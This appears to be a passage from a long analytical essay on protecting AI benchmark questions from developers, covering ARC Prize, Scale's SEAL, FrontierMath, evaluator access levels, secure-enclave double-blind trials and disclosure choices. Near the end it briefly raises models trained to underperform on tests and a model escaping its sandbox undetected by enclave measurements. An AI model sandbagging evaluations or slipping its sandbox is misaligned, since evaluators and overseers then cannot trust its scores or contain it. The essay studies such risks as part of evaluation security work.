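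So the safest questions are unavailable for testing the models that most people want to know about. ARC Prize uses the private set for a competition in which entrants hand over their systems for it to run. OpenAI wasn't going to hand over o3, so ARC Prize tested that model only on the semi-private set. As long as one side has to give its files to the other, either the model goes to the questions or the questions go to the model. (A secure enclave, a sealed processor mode that neither side can look into, is an attempt to avoid that choice.)

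ARC Prize also tries to limit how often it exposes the semi-private tasks. It chooses which models to test, and tells developers that its evaluations are no substitute for their own development tests. It switches off web search because a model could leak a task by pasting it into a search engine. It also requires a company's commercial API to bring in more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with many paying customers is under pressure to build models that work well in general. That theory has some merit, but having many customers did not stop Meta from entering a customised model in the Arena.

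To deal with slow leaks, ARC Prize releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores, since a shrinking gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked or that developers have overfitted to them. This check needs no help from the developer, but it can miss sizable leaks. If 12 of the 120 tasks leaked to a model that could already solve half of them, its score would rise by five points, barely more than the score's standard error of 4.6 points. Tracking many models on the same tasks removes some of this noise.

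The gap between public and semi-private scores can also shrink without a leak, because neither score can exceed 100%. ARC Prize lists ten entries at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark. On ARC-AGI-3, a leak of the semi-private tasks would widen the gap, because the public tasks are harder and models normally do better on the semi-private set.

ARC Prize applies the same comparison when it verifies outside submissions. For ARC-AGI-2, it accepts a new score if the public and semi-private results are within three points of each other. That standard is demanding for so few tasks, because a model that could solve half of all such tasks would, by chance alone, score more than three points away from 50% on a 120-task set about half the time.

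### Testing each developer only once

Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI companies, launched its SEAL leaderboards in May 2024. *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) says that by default models are eligible only "the first time their developers have one of their models prompted" with the test. The company gives API logging as the reason. After the first run, the developer may have the prompts in its logs, so scores from its later models are suspect.

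The provider can enforce this rule using its own records of whose models it has already tested, without relying on the developer's promises about its logs. The questions could still reach the developer in other ways, such as through a contractor who wrote some of them and later worked there.

The drawback is that a provider needs new questions for each later model from the same developer, which makes progress harder to measure. The provider can use each new set once with every developer, so getting quarterly results from the bug test would mean writing 200 programs a year. A developer can also use up its only clean attempt on a weak model.

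Scale AI allowed exceptions for "major launches" where it believed the risk of overfitting was low. It would include the model on the leaderboard but grey out the entry and note the risk. This is honest, but the models readers most want to see are also the most likely to get an exception.

Scale AI still states the first-exposure rule on its newer site, Scale Labs. But the site's leaderboard for rewriting code lists both Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and one for crisis support lists versions 1.2 and 1.3 of Meta's Muse Spark. Scale AI may have followed its rule by testing both models at the same time or replacing the prompts in between. It may also have made an exception, and some of its leaderboards use public questions, for which the rule would make little sense. The site's front page doesn't show which explanation applies to which entry, so a reader can't tell whether a given score came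 from a first exposure.

### What providers can see of their own tests

A provider also wants to know how developers use its test. If it posts the fifty programs publicly, it may learn how many people downloaded them, but not who ran the test, how often or why. A developer could score a saved copy of its model every night during training and keep the copies that did best.

If the provider keeps the programs and runs the test as a service, it knows who asked for each run and can count the runs. Arena, for example, was in a position to know about all of Meta's private variants before anyone else counted them. But a developer that saves the prompts from the first run can rebuild the test and use it without the provider knowing. ARC Prize can refuse to run its test for developers who want to use it as a development tool, but it can't refuse runs it doesn't know about.

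Sharing the files under contract gives the provider a partial view of how the test is used. The provider knows which companies have the test and can require them to report every run, but it has to trust those reports unless the contract also lets it inspect the companies' records. A contract that only bans training on the programs still allows a developer to use them to choose between versions of a model.

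Under any of these arrangements, the provider still cannot tell whether its test guided training, because a developer can train for a known format using its own examples. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July 2026, nearly four times GPT-5.6's score from earlier that month. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this with results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before its first move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below Opus 4.8.

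Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre of game, but Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, who leads ARC Prize, replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning. Both could be right. ARC Prize ran the test itself and knew how many times it had done so, but only Anthropic could say what the model had been trained on.

### Who could see what in FrontierMath

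Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the AI developer OpenAI commissioned 300 advanced maths problems for the benchmark from Epoch AI, a research organisation. OpenAI owned the problems and had access to the statements and solutions, apart from a held-out set. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

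This reversed the usual position of a test provider. OpenAI could run the problems on its own models as often as it liked, and Epoch AI had no way to count the runs. Other developers couldn't practise on the problems, and outside researchers couldn't check them for errors without asking one of the companies the benchmark ranked. The main protection was OpenAI's verbal agreement not to train on the material. In the comments on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, one person answered Epoch AI's description of the agreement with "Get that agreement in writing." The agreement as described didn't mention using the problems to choose between models, so a written version would still have needed to cover more than training. OpenAI staff denied that the problems had guided the development of o1 or o3, but Epoch AI couldn't check this.

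Epoch AI's account of the held-out set became less reassuring over time. In comments on LessWrong, it described a "separate, unseen holdout set" that OpenAI supported. It later clarified that it was still finalising a set of 50 problems, and that OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions. The set was therefore unfinished when OpenAI announced o3's record score.

Withholding only the solutions is sensible because a developer often receives the problem statements anyway. If Epoch AI tests an OpenAI model through OpenAI's API, OpenAI receives the statements, but the solutions never have to leave Epoch AI. Solutions to hard maths problems are also worth protecting because a developer can't produce them as easily as it could find a faulty line in a short program. It could still hire mathematicians to solve the problems, or have a model attempt each one many times and take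 the most common answer. With only 50 problems, the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of seven percentage points, so Epoch AI could detect a large advantage from seeing the solutions but would easily miss a five-point advantage.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about OpenAI's involvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that they had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential and that most believed only Epoch AI would use them. Under its contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly. It didn't have permission when it announced the benchmark in November 2024, and received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. The contract had allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but it hadn't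 done so systematically.

Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to publish the same information. These disclosures would tell readers who can see the test, but they wouldn't show Epoch AI how OpenAI uses the problems it already has. OpenAI has also commissioned a harder extension of the benchmark.

### Test secrecy and levels of access

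Outside evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities often complain that they see too little of the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. At AL1, the evaluator can send prompts and read the outputs, including those of versions without safety training, and gets basic information about the model. AL2 adds some access to the model's workings, such as token probabilities, and the ability to fine-tune it. AL3 adds full access to the model's internal activity and detailed information about its training data. The evaluator has at least 20 working days at the first two levels and longer at the third. The proposal is meant to clarify the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access without defining it.

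All three levels describe what the developer gives the evaluator, but none specifies what the developer may see or keep of the evaluator's test. An evaluator with AL3 access could still send every question through a system that the developer logs.

Giving evaluators deeper access to a model may make their questions less private, because developers will want to watch more closely when more is at stake. Charnock and colleagues recommend safeguards such as audit trails, which record the files evaluators open and the operations they run. These records help protect the model, but they also show the developer how the test works.

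Some parts of the scheme would help providers keep a test private. With more time, an evaluator could write new questions for each model instead of reusing old ones. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. AL3's detailed information about training data could help a provider look for leaks, especially if it included permission to run searches. But searching for program 14 would reveal it to whoever runs the search system. Searching for the canary string would be safer because it reveals only the marker, though it would miss copies without the marker. Charnock and colleagues found no leading company that had disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires.

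The levels don't cover secrecy, so a provider would have to report it separately. The provider could state whether the developer was able to log the prompts, and whether anything stronger than a promise prevented logging. Readers could then distinguish an AL1 evaluation run under a zero-retention agreement from one run with no such protection.

### Bargaining power and the White House commitments

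These arrangements depend on which side needs the other more. Either side can walk away from a voluntary test, as ARC Prize did with Fable 5, but if the provider does so, its ranking will lack one of the models its readers care about most. This would help explain Scale AI's exception for major launches. Epoch AI had approached several potential funders before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, which may help explain why it accepted such restrictive terms.

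CX Today attributes Anthropic's change of retention policy to objections from business customers, who have their own privacy obligations and spend far more than test providers do. This suggests that business customers have more influence over Anthropic than test providers have. ARC Prize seems to have benefited from a concession made to those customers.

Regulation could change this, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly written requirement could favor evaluators too much. If the law obliged developers to accept evaluators on almost any terms, an evaluator with poor security could put the model's weights at risk.

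The United States has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 3 December 2026, officials from the White House's AI task force met with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They set dates for parts of an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026). Companies face no penalty for missing the date, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding".

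If the companies keep this promise, their bargaining position will change a little, because they can't turn every auditor away. But a company can still reject any particular auditor and prefer one that lets it log everything. The short deadline makes that more likely, because signing standard terms is quicker than negotiating special ones. An auditor also depends on the company for its fee, which gives it a reason not to push back on access terms.

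An auditor hired by a company might run secret tests on the model, or it might only review the company's own test reports and procedures, in which case there would be no questions to hide. If it runs tests, its contract must settle whether the company may store the prompts, which version of the model the company must supply, and whether anyone outside will see the results. Stan (2026) reports further dates in January for control standards and board reviews in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The standards could set minimum terms for auditors, such as a ban on training models on their prompts, but the companies should already have signed their contracts by then.

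## Testing inside a secure enclave that hides questions and weights

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. It lets the developer and the test provider run a test without either handing its files to the other. The provider of the bug test sends in its fifty programs, the developer sends in its model, and software that both have agreed on runs the test, releases the result and deletes the rest.

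Before sending anything, each side needs good reason to believe that nobody can look into the enclave and that it is running the agreed software.

### How an enclave encrypts memory and proves which software it runs

Cloud customers can already encrypt their files on disk and as they travel across a network. But a program has to work on readable data, and whoever operates the machine can normally read that data from its memory. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, describes how an enclave prevents this. The processor decrypts data as it arrives from the memory chips, works on it, and encrypts it again before writing it back. Trask and colleagues add that the processor creates a new encryption key each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. No software, including the cloud company's, can read the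 key.

The chip proves which software it is running by signing messages with a different, permanent private key. It derives this key from secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

The chip signs a report of measurements, called an attestation. Each measurement is a hash, a short string computed from a piece of software. Changing even one character of the software produces a completely different hash. Each layer of software measures the next before starting it, from the firmware that boots the machine, through the operating system, to the program that runs the test.

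An attestation shows only that the enclave is running particular software, which could still be unsafe. If the software allowed remote logins, an administrator could log in and change it after the chip had signed the report. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a bot that runs in an enclave but sends its prompts to Claude through Anthropic's API, so Anthropic receives them even though the enclave works correctly. The bug test would have the same problem if its scorer sent the replies to another company's model for grading.

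The provider therefore has to know what the measured software does. Trask and colleagues propose publishing the source code and making the builds reproducible, so that anyone who compiles it gets an identical file with the same hash. The provider can compile the source itself or rely on someone it trusts to do so. If a developer substituted different software, one honest person could expose it by publishing the mismatch.

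The provider then checks the enclave before releasing any data. It sends a random number and asks for an attestation that includes it, so that nobody can reuse an old one. It traces the attestation's signature back to the manufacturer and compares every measurement with the value it expects. The attestation also contains a public key that the enclave created at start-up. The provider uses this key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The developer does the same checks before sending the model. If any measurement is wrong, neither sends anything.

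It's easy to get these checks wrong. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of Meta's system for summarising users' messages inside enclaves, technically called trusted execution environments (TEEs). Before launch, the auditors found 28 issues, eight of them serious. The system loaded some settings after taking the measurements, so an insider could have added malicious code without changing the hash. Its attestations also lacked the random number, so an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have reused its report indefinitely. Meta fixed 16 of the issues fully and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. The auditors think other enclave systems are likely to repeat such mistakes, and a small test provider will have fewer people than Meta to look for them.

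### Who the two sides still have to trust

Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which holds the certification keys and writes the lowest layers of firmware. Those layers are closed-source, so outsiders can't rebuild them. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the manufacturer would have to collude to break the enclave's guarantees.

ANSSI is much less confident. It calls the technology "not secure enough to protect data integrity and confidentiality against a hostile administrator" who makes targeted attacks, and tells users not to rely on it if they think their cloud company might be hostile. Manufacturers don't promise protection against physical attacks. The agency still recommends enclaves as an extra layer of defence because they make several kinds of attack harder.

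SecurityWeek reported that researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves with a physical attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory and used the data it captured to recover the keys. These included attestation keys, which an attacker could use to make unprotected AI software appear to be running in an enclave. The attack requires physical access to the server, which rules out most attackers but not the company that owns the building where the server is kept.

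If the developer owns the cloud that hosts the enclave, the test provider has to trust the developer not to tamper with the machines. If the test provider hosts the enclave, the developer faces the same risk with its model's weights. Using a third company's data centre keeps both of them away from the hardware, but then both have to trust that company. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the AI chip and its memory in an enclosure that wipes the chip's secret keys if anyone tampers with it. This would directly address attacks like TEE.fail, but the design is for future hardware and still has several unsolved engineering problems.

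### Why secret code needs more than an enclave

Trask and colleagues illustrate the basic use of an enclave with two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short open-source program that takes two numbers and outputs the name of the richer person. Each checks the attestation, sends in their balance and reads the answer.

The millionaires can do this because they have both read the whole program. In an AI test, the code may be secret as well as the data. The developer's inference code, which runs the model, can reveal how the model works, and the provider's scoring code can reveal how answers are scored. So neither side can read all the code to confirm that it won't copy its own files out of the enclave.

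The proposed solution relies on secret code being built from public functions. A model's inference code mostly adds and multiplies large tables of numbers using functions from open-source libraries, and the developer's secret is how it arranges them. The two sides can therefore agree on a list of permitted functions, none of which can send data over a network or write it somewhere it might leak from. The developer hides the sensitive parts of its code, and a tool in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on the list. The provider can hide parts of its scoring code in the same way.

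Such a list controls how code can send data out, but the result also carries information. A score on the bug test is a whole number from 0 to 50, which is less than six bits, far too little to contain even one of the programs. Fifty full replies could contain far more, since a model can be made to repeat its prompt. So the two sides also have to agree on who receives the score and who receives the replies. The provider could take the replies and give the developer only the score.

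The developer has the opposite concern, that scoring code might hide parts of the model in the results it sends out. The risk is greater when evaluators want to study the model's internal activity. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that would provide measurements of this activity without revealing the weights, and limits on how much information can leave the enclave.

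### A double-blind evaluation from agreement to result

Trask and colleagues call a test double-blind if the developer can't see the questions and the evaluator can't see the weights. Their procedure uses PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined. For the bug test, the procedure would work as follows.

1. The provider collects its fifty programs and scoring code, the developer collects its weights and inference code, and they confirm that they want to run the test together.
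2. One of them rents an enclave and starts it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers over it.
3. Each of them requests an attestation and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each uploads a mock version of its secret files. The provider might supply five invented programs and the developer a toy model, so that each can write and debug its code without seeing the real thing.
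5. Each uploads its real files and code, with any secret parts of the code hidden.
6. Each reviews the other's code, along with confirmation that the hidden parts use only permitted functions, and approves it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they agreed should get it. The enclave then shuts down.

Testing inside a secure enclave would remove several advantages a developer has when the test runs through its own API. The developer wouldn't receive the test programs, so it couldn't train on them, grade the replies itself or rebuild the test for private use. Every run would need the provider's approval, so the provider could count the runs.

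The developer couldn't see the prompts, so it would lose its usual means of spotting misuse or attempts to work out the model's design. A limit in the approved code on the number and length of replies would make the design harder to work out.

### The trials of 2024 and 2026

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an early trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Neither organisation supplied any secret material. GPT-2, an old model with public weights, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from the CAMEL-bio dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The enclave ran on an NVIDIA H100, a processor for AI work, in Microsoft's cloud.

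The trial was meant to test the procedure, and its five rows were too few to learn anything useful about a model. With everyone on the same call, preparing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so people spent about 96% of the time reading, discussing and approving. They also had an easier job than in a real test, because the model's architecture was public and nobody tried to hide it.

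Google DeepMind announced the first trial with real secrets on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists the partners as OpenMined, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the research institute AVERI and MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps private. The model ran on a single H100 GPU in Google's cloud, and Intel's technology encrypted the main processor's memory.

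AVERI ran the first test, using prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark. According to MLCommons, AILuminate has over 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories, and 1,200 prompts are public as a demonstration. The test used prompts from a reserve that no model had processed, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's replies and had its own staff grade them. Singapore's institute then ran a separate private set of prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses in either test.

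Trask and colleagues' technical paper on the trial reports no scores, so it adds nothing to public knowledge of Gemini's safety. The trial's achievement was that several organisations, including Google and its lawyers and security staff, trusted the arrangement enough to put real secrets into it.

The paper also gives reasons to qualify Isaac and colleagues' statement that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Gemini's inference code uses proprietary functions, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. The evaluators therefore couldn't inspect all the code or check all of it against a list of permitted functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this. But the list was supposed to stop hidden code from sending out the questions, and in this trial it didn't cover some of the hidden code that handled them.

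The attestation had gaps too. Google publishes the source code and expected measurements for the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated the build process. But they can't reproduce the hash of an individual build, because each build includes private signing keys. Google's own service also signs and verifies the attestation report. Google was the developer under test, owned the machines and was part of the checking process. ANSSI advises against relying on an enclave in a situation close to this one.

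None of this suggests that Google looked at the prompts. Reading them would have taken a deliberate attack, whereas in an ordinary API test a developer can keep them by accident. The trial's setup therefore protected well against accidental leaks but less well against a developer determined to cheat. The 2024 trial protected better against deliberate cheating because Microsoft and NVIDIA, neither of which was under test, ran the verification. But if Google did the same with a real model, it would have to put the model's weights on a competitor's machines.

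Model size is another limit. Flash Lite fits on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 H100s for the weights alone. Trask and colleagues say frontier models are growing beyond that size and will need clusters of connected enclaves, which they plan to try next.

They identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, as in 2024. They want to automate enough of the process that users would only need to look for something like the padlock icon in a web browser. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

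### What encryption costs in computing time

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but the figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article on the H100. They report no timings from the Gemini trial. The account of the 2024 trial also takes the same figure from an outside source.

Other measurements suggest the figure is roughly right for ordinary use. In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) timed four public models on an H100 with and without encryption. With encryption, the two largest language models took 1% to 2% longer, an image model 5% longer, and a small language model 18% longer. They ran only ten samples per model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

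McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report results for a much larger model, GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters and ran on eight H200 processors. Their company, Tinfoil, sells enclave services. Encryption slowed the model by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% when the testers attached tools for reading its internal activity.

The tools increase the overhead because they add traffic between the main processor and the AI processor, and encryption mainly slows that traffic. Normally, the software records a long sequence of instructions once and replays it with a single command for each token. The tools can't copy out internal activity during a replay, so the main processor has to send the instructions one by one. In the post's timings for another model, sending them individually made the job take 3.6 times as long before any encryption.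 Most of the extra time therefore came from looking inside the model rather than from encryption, and McCann-Sayles and Verma think better-designed tools could avoid some of it.

An enclave without an AI processor is far more expensive. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran a compressed version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an AI processor without an enclave, or about 48 times as much. (The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but that figure compares the two kinds of processor without an enclave.)

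### Trusted intermediaries and other options

More simply, both sides can send their files to an organisation they trust, which runs the test and reports the result. Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft Research compare this arrangement with an enclave and three other options. The timings in the table are for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a test with 5,153 items.

| Who runs the test | What each side has to trust | Time per item | Data sent in total |
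|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, through its API | The provider trusts the developer with the questions | Not timed | Not measured |
| Provider, on its own computers | The developer trusts the provider with the weights, unless they are public | Not timed | Not measured |
| Intermediary | Both trust the intermediary with everything | 0.053 seconds | 26 GB |
| Enclave | Both trust the hardware and the agreed software | 0.054 seconds | 26 GB |
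| Both together, using cryptography | Both trust the mathematics, and each other to follow the procedure | 12.3 seconds | 199,000 GB |

In the cryptographic option, the two sides' computers exchange scrambled messages and jointly work out the answers without either side seeing the other's data. Neither side has to trust a chip manufacturer. But the whole test would take about 17.5 hours, against less than five minutes in an enclave, even though the model is tiny by current standards. The method also assumes that both sides know the model's architecture, which commercial developers often want to hide. The fastest versions protect the data only if both sides follow the agreed procedure faithfully.

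An intermediary is nearly as fast as an enclave and avoids the problem of secret code, since it can read everything. It can also use judgement, so if program 31 has two faulty lines, a competent intermediary may notice and tell the provider, whereas an enclave will just run the program. For tests of modest commercial value, an intermediary may well be the better choice.

Finding an intermediary that a leading developer will trust with its weights is difficult. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark. Holding several companies' most valuable files at once would make an intermediary an attractive target for thieves, and it would have to convince everyone that it had deleted the files afterwards. Petrie and colleagues point out that rival governments would find it even harder to agree on an intermediary.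 An enclave and an intermediary can also work together. An independent organisation could host the enclave and review both sides' code without being able to read the questions or weights directly.

### What an enclave can't fix

An enclave protects questions only once they enter it. If ARC Prize moved its semi-private puzzles into one, the developers that had already received them through their APIs might still have copies. That is why the Gemini trial's use of fresh prompts was important. An enclave also can't stop a developer from writing its own questions in a familiar format and training on them.

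A flawed test is still flawed inside an enclave, where fewer people can find the flaws. An attestation would show that the bug test ran exactly as written, including program 31 with its two faulty lines. If only a total score left the enclave, even the provider couldn't read the transcripts to look for cheating or bad questions. AVERI avoided this problem by receiving the replies.

Rajore and colleagues suggest that an auditor check a random sample of a private test. If fewer than 95% of the items are good, the chance that 100 random ones all pass is at most 0.6%. However, the auditor sees those 100 items, and the method suits large tests better than small ones. For example, if three of the fifty bug-test programs were bad, an auditor who checked 20 at random would miss all three about 21% of the time.

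A dishonest provider could show the auditor a good test and then run a bad one. To prevent this, providers can first publish a cryptographic commitment to every item, which Rajore and colleagues compare to a locked box whose contents nobody can change. An enclave can then confirm that the items it receives match the commitments. Without an enclave, the provider would need to prove the match with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

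The model can still recognise a test, because it has to read the questions. Petrie and colleagues call making tests robust against models trained to underperform "a very difficult open problem". Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help with tests of dangerous abilities, because if a model tried to alter its own weights or its sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop. That seems too optimistic, because the measurements record software as it loads. A model that broke out of its sandbox while running wouldn't necessarily change any hash, and ANSSI warns that memory added later doesn't appear in the attestation.

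Finally, a developer could submit one model for testing and sell another. Schnabl and colleagues propose a way to check that the two match. During the test, the enclave computes hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, then signs a statement that links these hashes to the result and goes into a public log. The developer also serves the model to customers from an enclave, which checks the model's hash against the log and does not start if they differ. Each customer can receive signed evidence that a reply came from the model that earned the published score.

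This would have exposed the difference between Meta's Arena entry and the version it released. But the developer would have to run its commercial service in enclaves, and even a small update to the model would change the hash and require a new test. Schnabl and colleagues allow one exception, in which the developer tests a compressed model and serves the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed model was made from the full one. That statement does not prove that the two behave alike. In their experiment, the compressed Llama scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test and the uncompressed one scored 58.9%.

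## Which parts of a test to disclose, and to whom

A provider that has kept its questions away from the developer still has to decide what to tell everyone else. It can disclose some parts of the test and withhold others, because some parts help readers much more than they help someone who wants to game the score. The provider of the bug test could decide separately about each part.

| Part of the test | What it gives readers | What it gives someone gaming the test |
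|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the result bears on their own decision | Almost nothing |
| Construct (the ability the provider wants to measure) | Something to judge the programs against | A skill to train, which the provider wants anyway |
| Sample items | The format and rough difficulty | Enough to generate thousands of similar programs |
| Full items | A way to find mistakes and gaps, and to rerun the test | Everything needed to memorise it |
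| Answer key | A way to check the marking | Little for short programs, a lot where answers are expensive to work out |
| Scorer | Whether correct answers can lose marks | Loopholes, and mistakes that cost nothing |
| Prompts and settings | A way to repeat the run and see whether the model had a fair chance | Wording by which a model could recognise the test |
| Transcripts | Evidence of cheating, refusals and misunderstandings | The items themselves, quoted in full |
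| Scores | A comparison between models | A guide for choosing between variants |

The provider can split some of these further. Transcripts of the bug test quote the programs, but the provider can report how many transcripts showed cheating or refusals without publishing their text. It can publish the standing instructions and the temperature setting without the programs. A developer learns much less from an overall score with a margin of error than from a list of the programs its model failed.

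### Private content and public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong and colleagues divide a test into content and design. Content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching a model's output to the key, and how the provider combines the results into one number. Design is the construct, meaning what the test is supposed to measure, and the evidence that the scores measure it. They propose that providers keep the content private and make the design fully public.

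Truong and colleagues count the scorer as content, partly because developers can optimise for a formula they know, as they can with Chatbot Arena's ratings. But they also list "scoring criteria" among the things a transparent design should reveal. One way to reconcile these positions is to publish the scoring rule in words and keep its implementation private. Readers of the bug test need to know that a near miss earns nothing, and knowing this hardly helps anyone cheat. The scoring code is riskier to publish because it may contain a flaw that lets a cheat earn points for no work.

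Truong and colleagues compare five existing tests.

| Test | Content | Design |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, the US college admissions exam | Confidential questions and supervised sittings | Detailed specifications, and studies of how well scores predict college grades |
| NIST's face recognition tests | Private photographs, often still private after the test | Published protocols and detailed results |
| Scale AI's SEAL | Private questions | Broad categories and general methods, with the specifics hidden |
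| Chatbot Arena | New prompts from visitors, combined by a public formula | Open rules, with data released afterwards |
| Stanford's HELM | Public, except for some medical items that contain patient data | 42 scenarios and seven kinds of metric, all documented |

The SAT comes closest to the proposal, but its questions are easier to keep secret. A student leaves the exam remembering a few questions, while an API delivers every question to the developer word for word. HELM achieves about half of the proposal, since anyone can check it but anyone can also train on it. SEAL achieves roughly the other half, because it is hard to train on but outsiders can't check it.

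The Arena's prompts are new rather than secret. Truong and colleagues call them "highly private" but also say that the Arena releases all of them, and the two statements are consistent only if "private" refers to prompts that nobody has typed yet. Developers can't memorise those prompts in advance, but they can still learn what Arena visitors tend to ask, which was enough to double a model's win rate in Singh and colleagues' experiment.

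NIST's face recognition tests show that a provider can publish detailed results without releasing any test items. For a 2019 report on demographic differences, NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs of over 8 million people. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, told developers that NIST would report error rates for particular population groups and types of image. A police force could therefore learn how often an algorithm mistakes one person for another, and in which groups, without seeing any of the test photographs.

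NIST can do this because developers hand over their software, which runs on NIST's computers and must not contact any server. If NIST catches the software trying to, it stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes the organisation's reports. Developers may submit only once every four months, in part "to limit the rate at which developers can tune to the test data". A company that sells access to a large language model would be much less willing to hand over the model itself. NIST is nevertheless trying a similar arrangement for AI models. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a voluntary programme that tests models on hidden data in an isolated environment. The programme begins with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, so it isn't yet a general test of leading chatbots.

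The five cases illustrate the proposal but don't test it. Truong and colleagues used their own judgement to rate each AI test's privacy, openness and trustworthiness from low to high. They have no example of a provider that switched to their model and then saw less gaming or more trust.

### When a public design helps developers train for the test

Hiding the questions doesn't prevent narrow training, because a developer that knows the format can write its own practice programs. The earlier argument for secret tests depended on the developer not being sure what was in the provider's collection, and a complete public specification removes that uncertainty.

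Disclosing what a test covers does more harm when the test covers its stated construct poorly. Suppose a provider says that its test measures fault-finding in real software. If the test includes many languages, program sizes and kinds of fault, a developer that trains for that description will have to build a model that finds faults. If it consists of fifty short Python programs, the developer can train for a much easier task. But the narrow coverage is also what readers most need to know about, because it means the score is little evidence of how well the model finds faults in large C programs.

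The provider can give readers and developers the same facts but release them in stages. Before the test, it announces what the test measures and the broad areas it may cover. With the results, it publishes the actual mix of languages and formats, which it then changes for the next round. Readers can see how broad the test was without developers learning the next mix. This works only if the provider keeps adding new kinds of task, which many benchmarks do only slowly.

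NIST takes a middle course. Grother and colleagues named the types of photograph in the test, such as visa photos and mugshots, and pointed developers to public collections of some of these types. But they refused to supply training images and warned that the few images they sent for checking the software might not be representative of the test.

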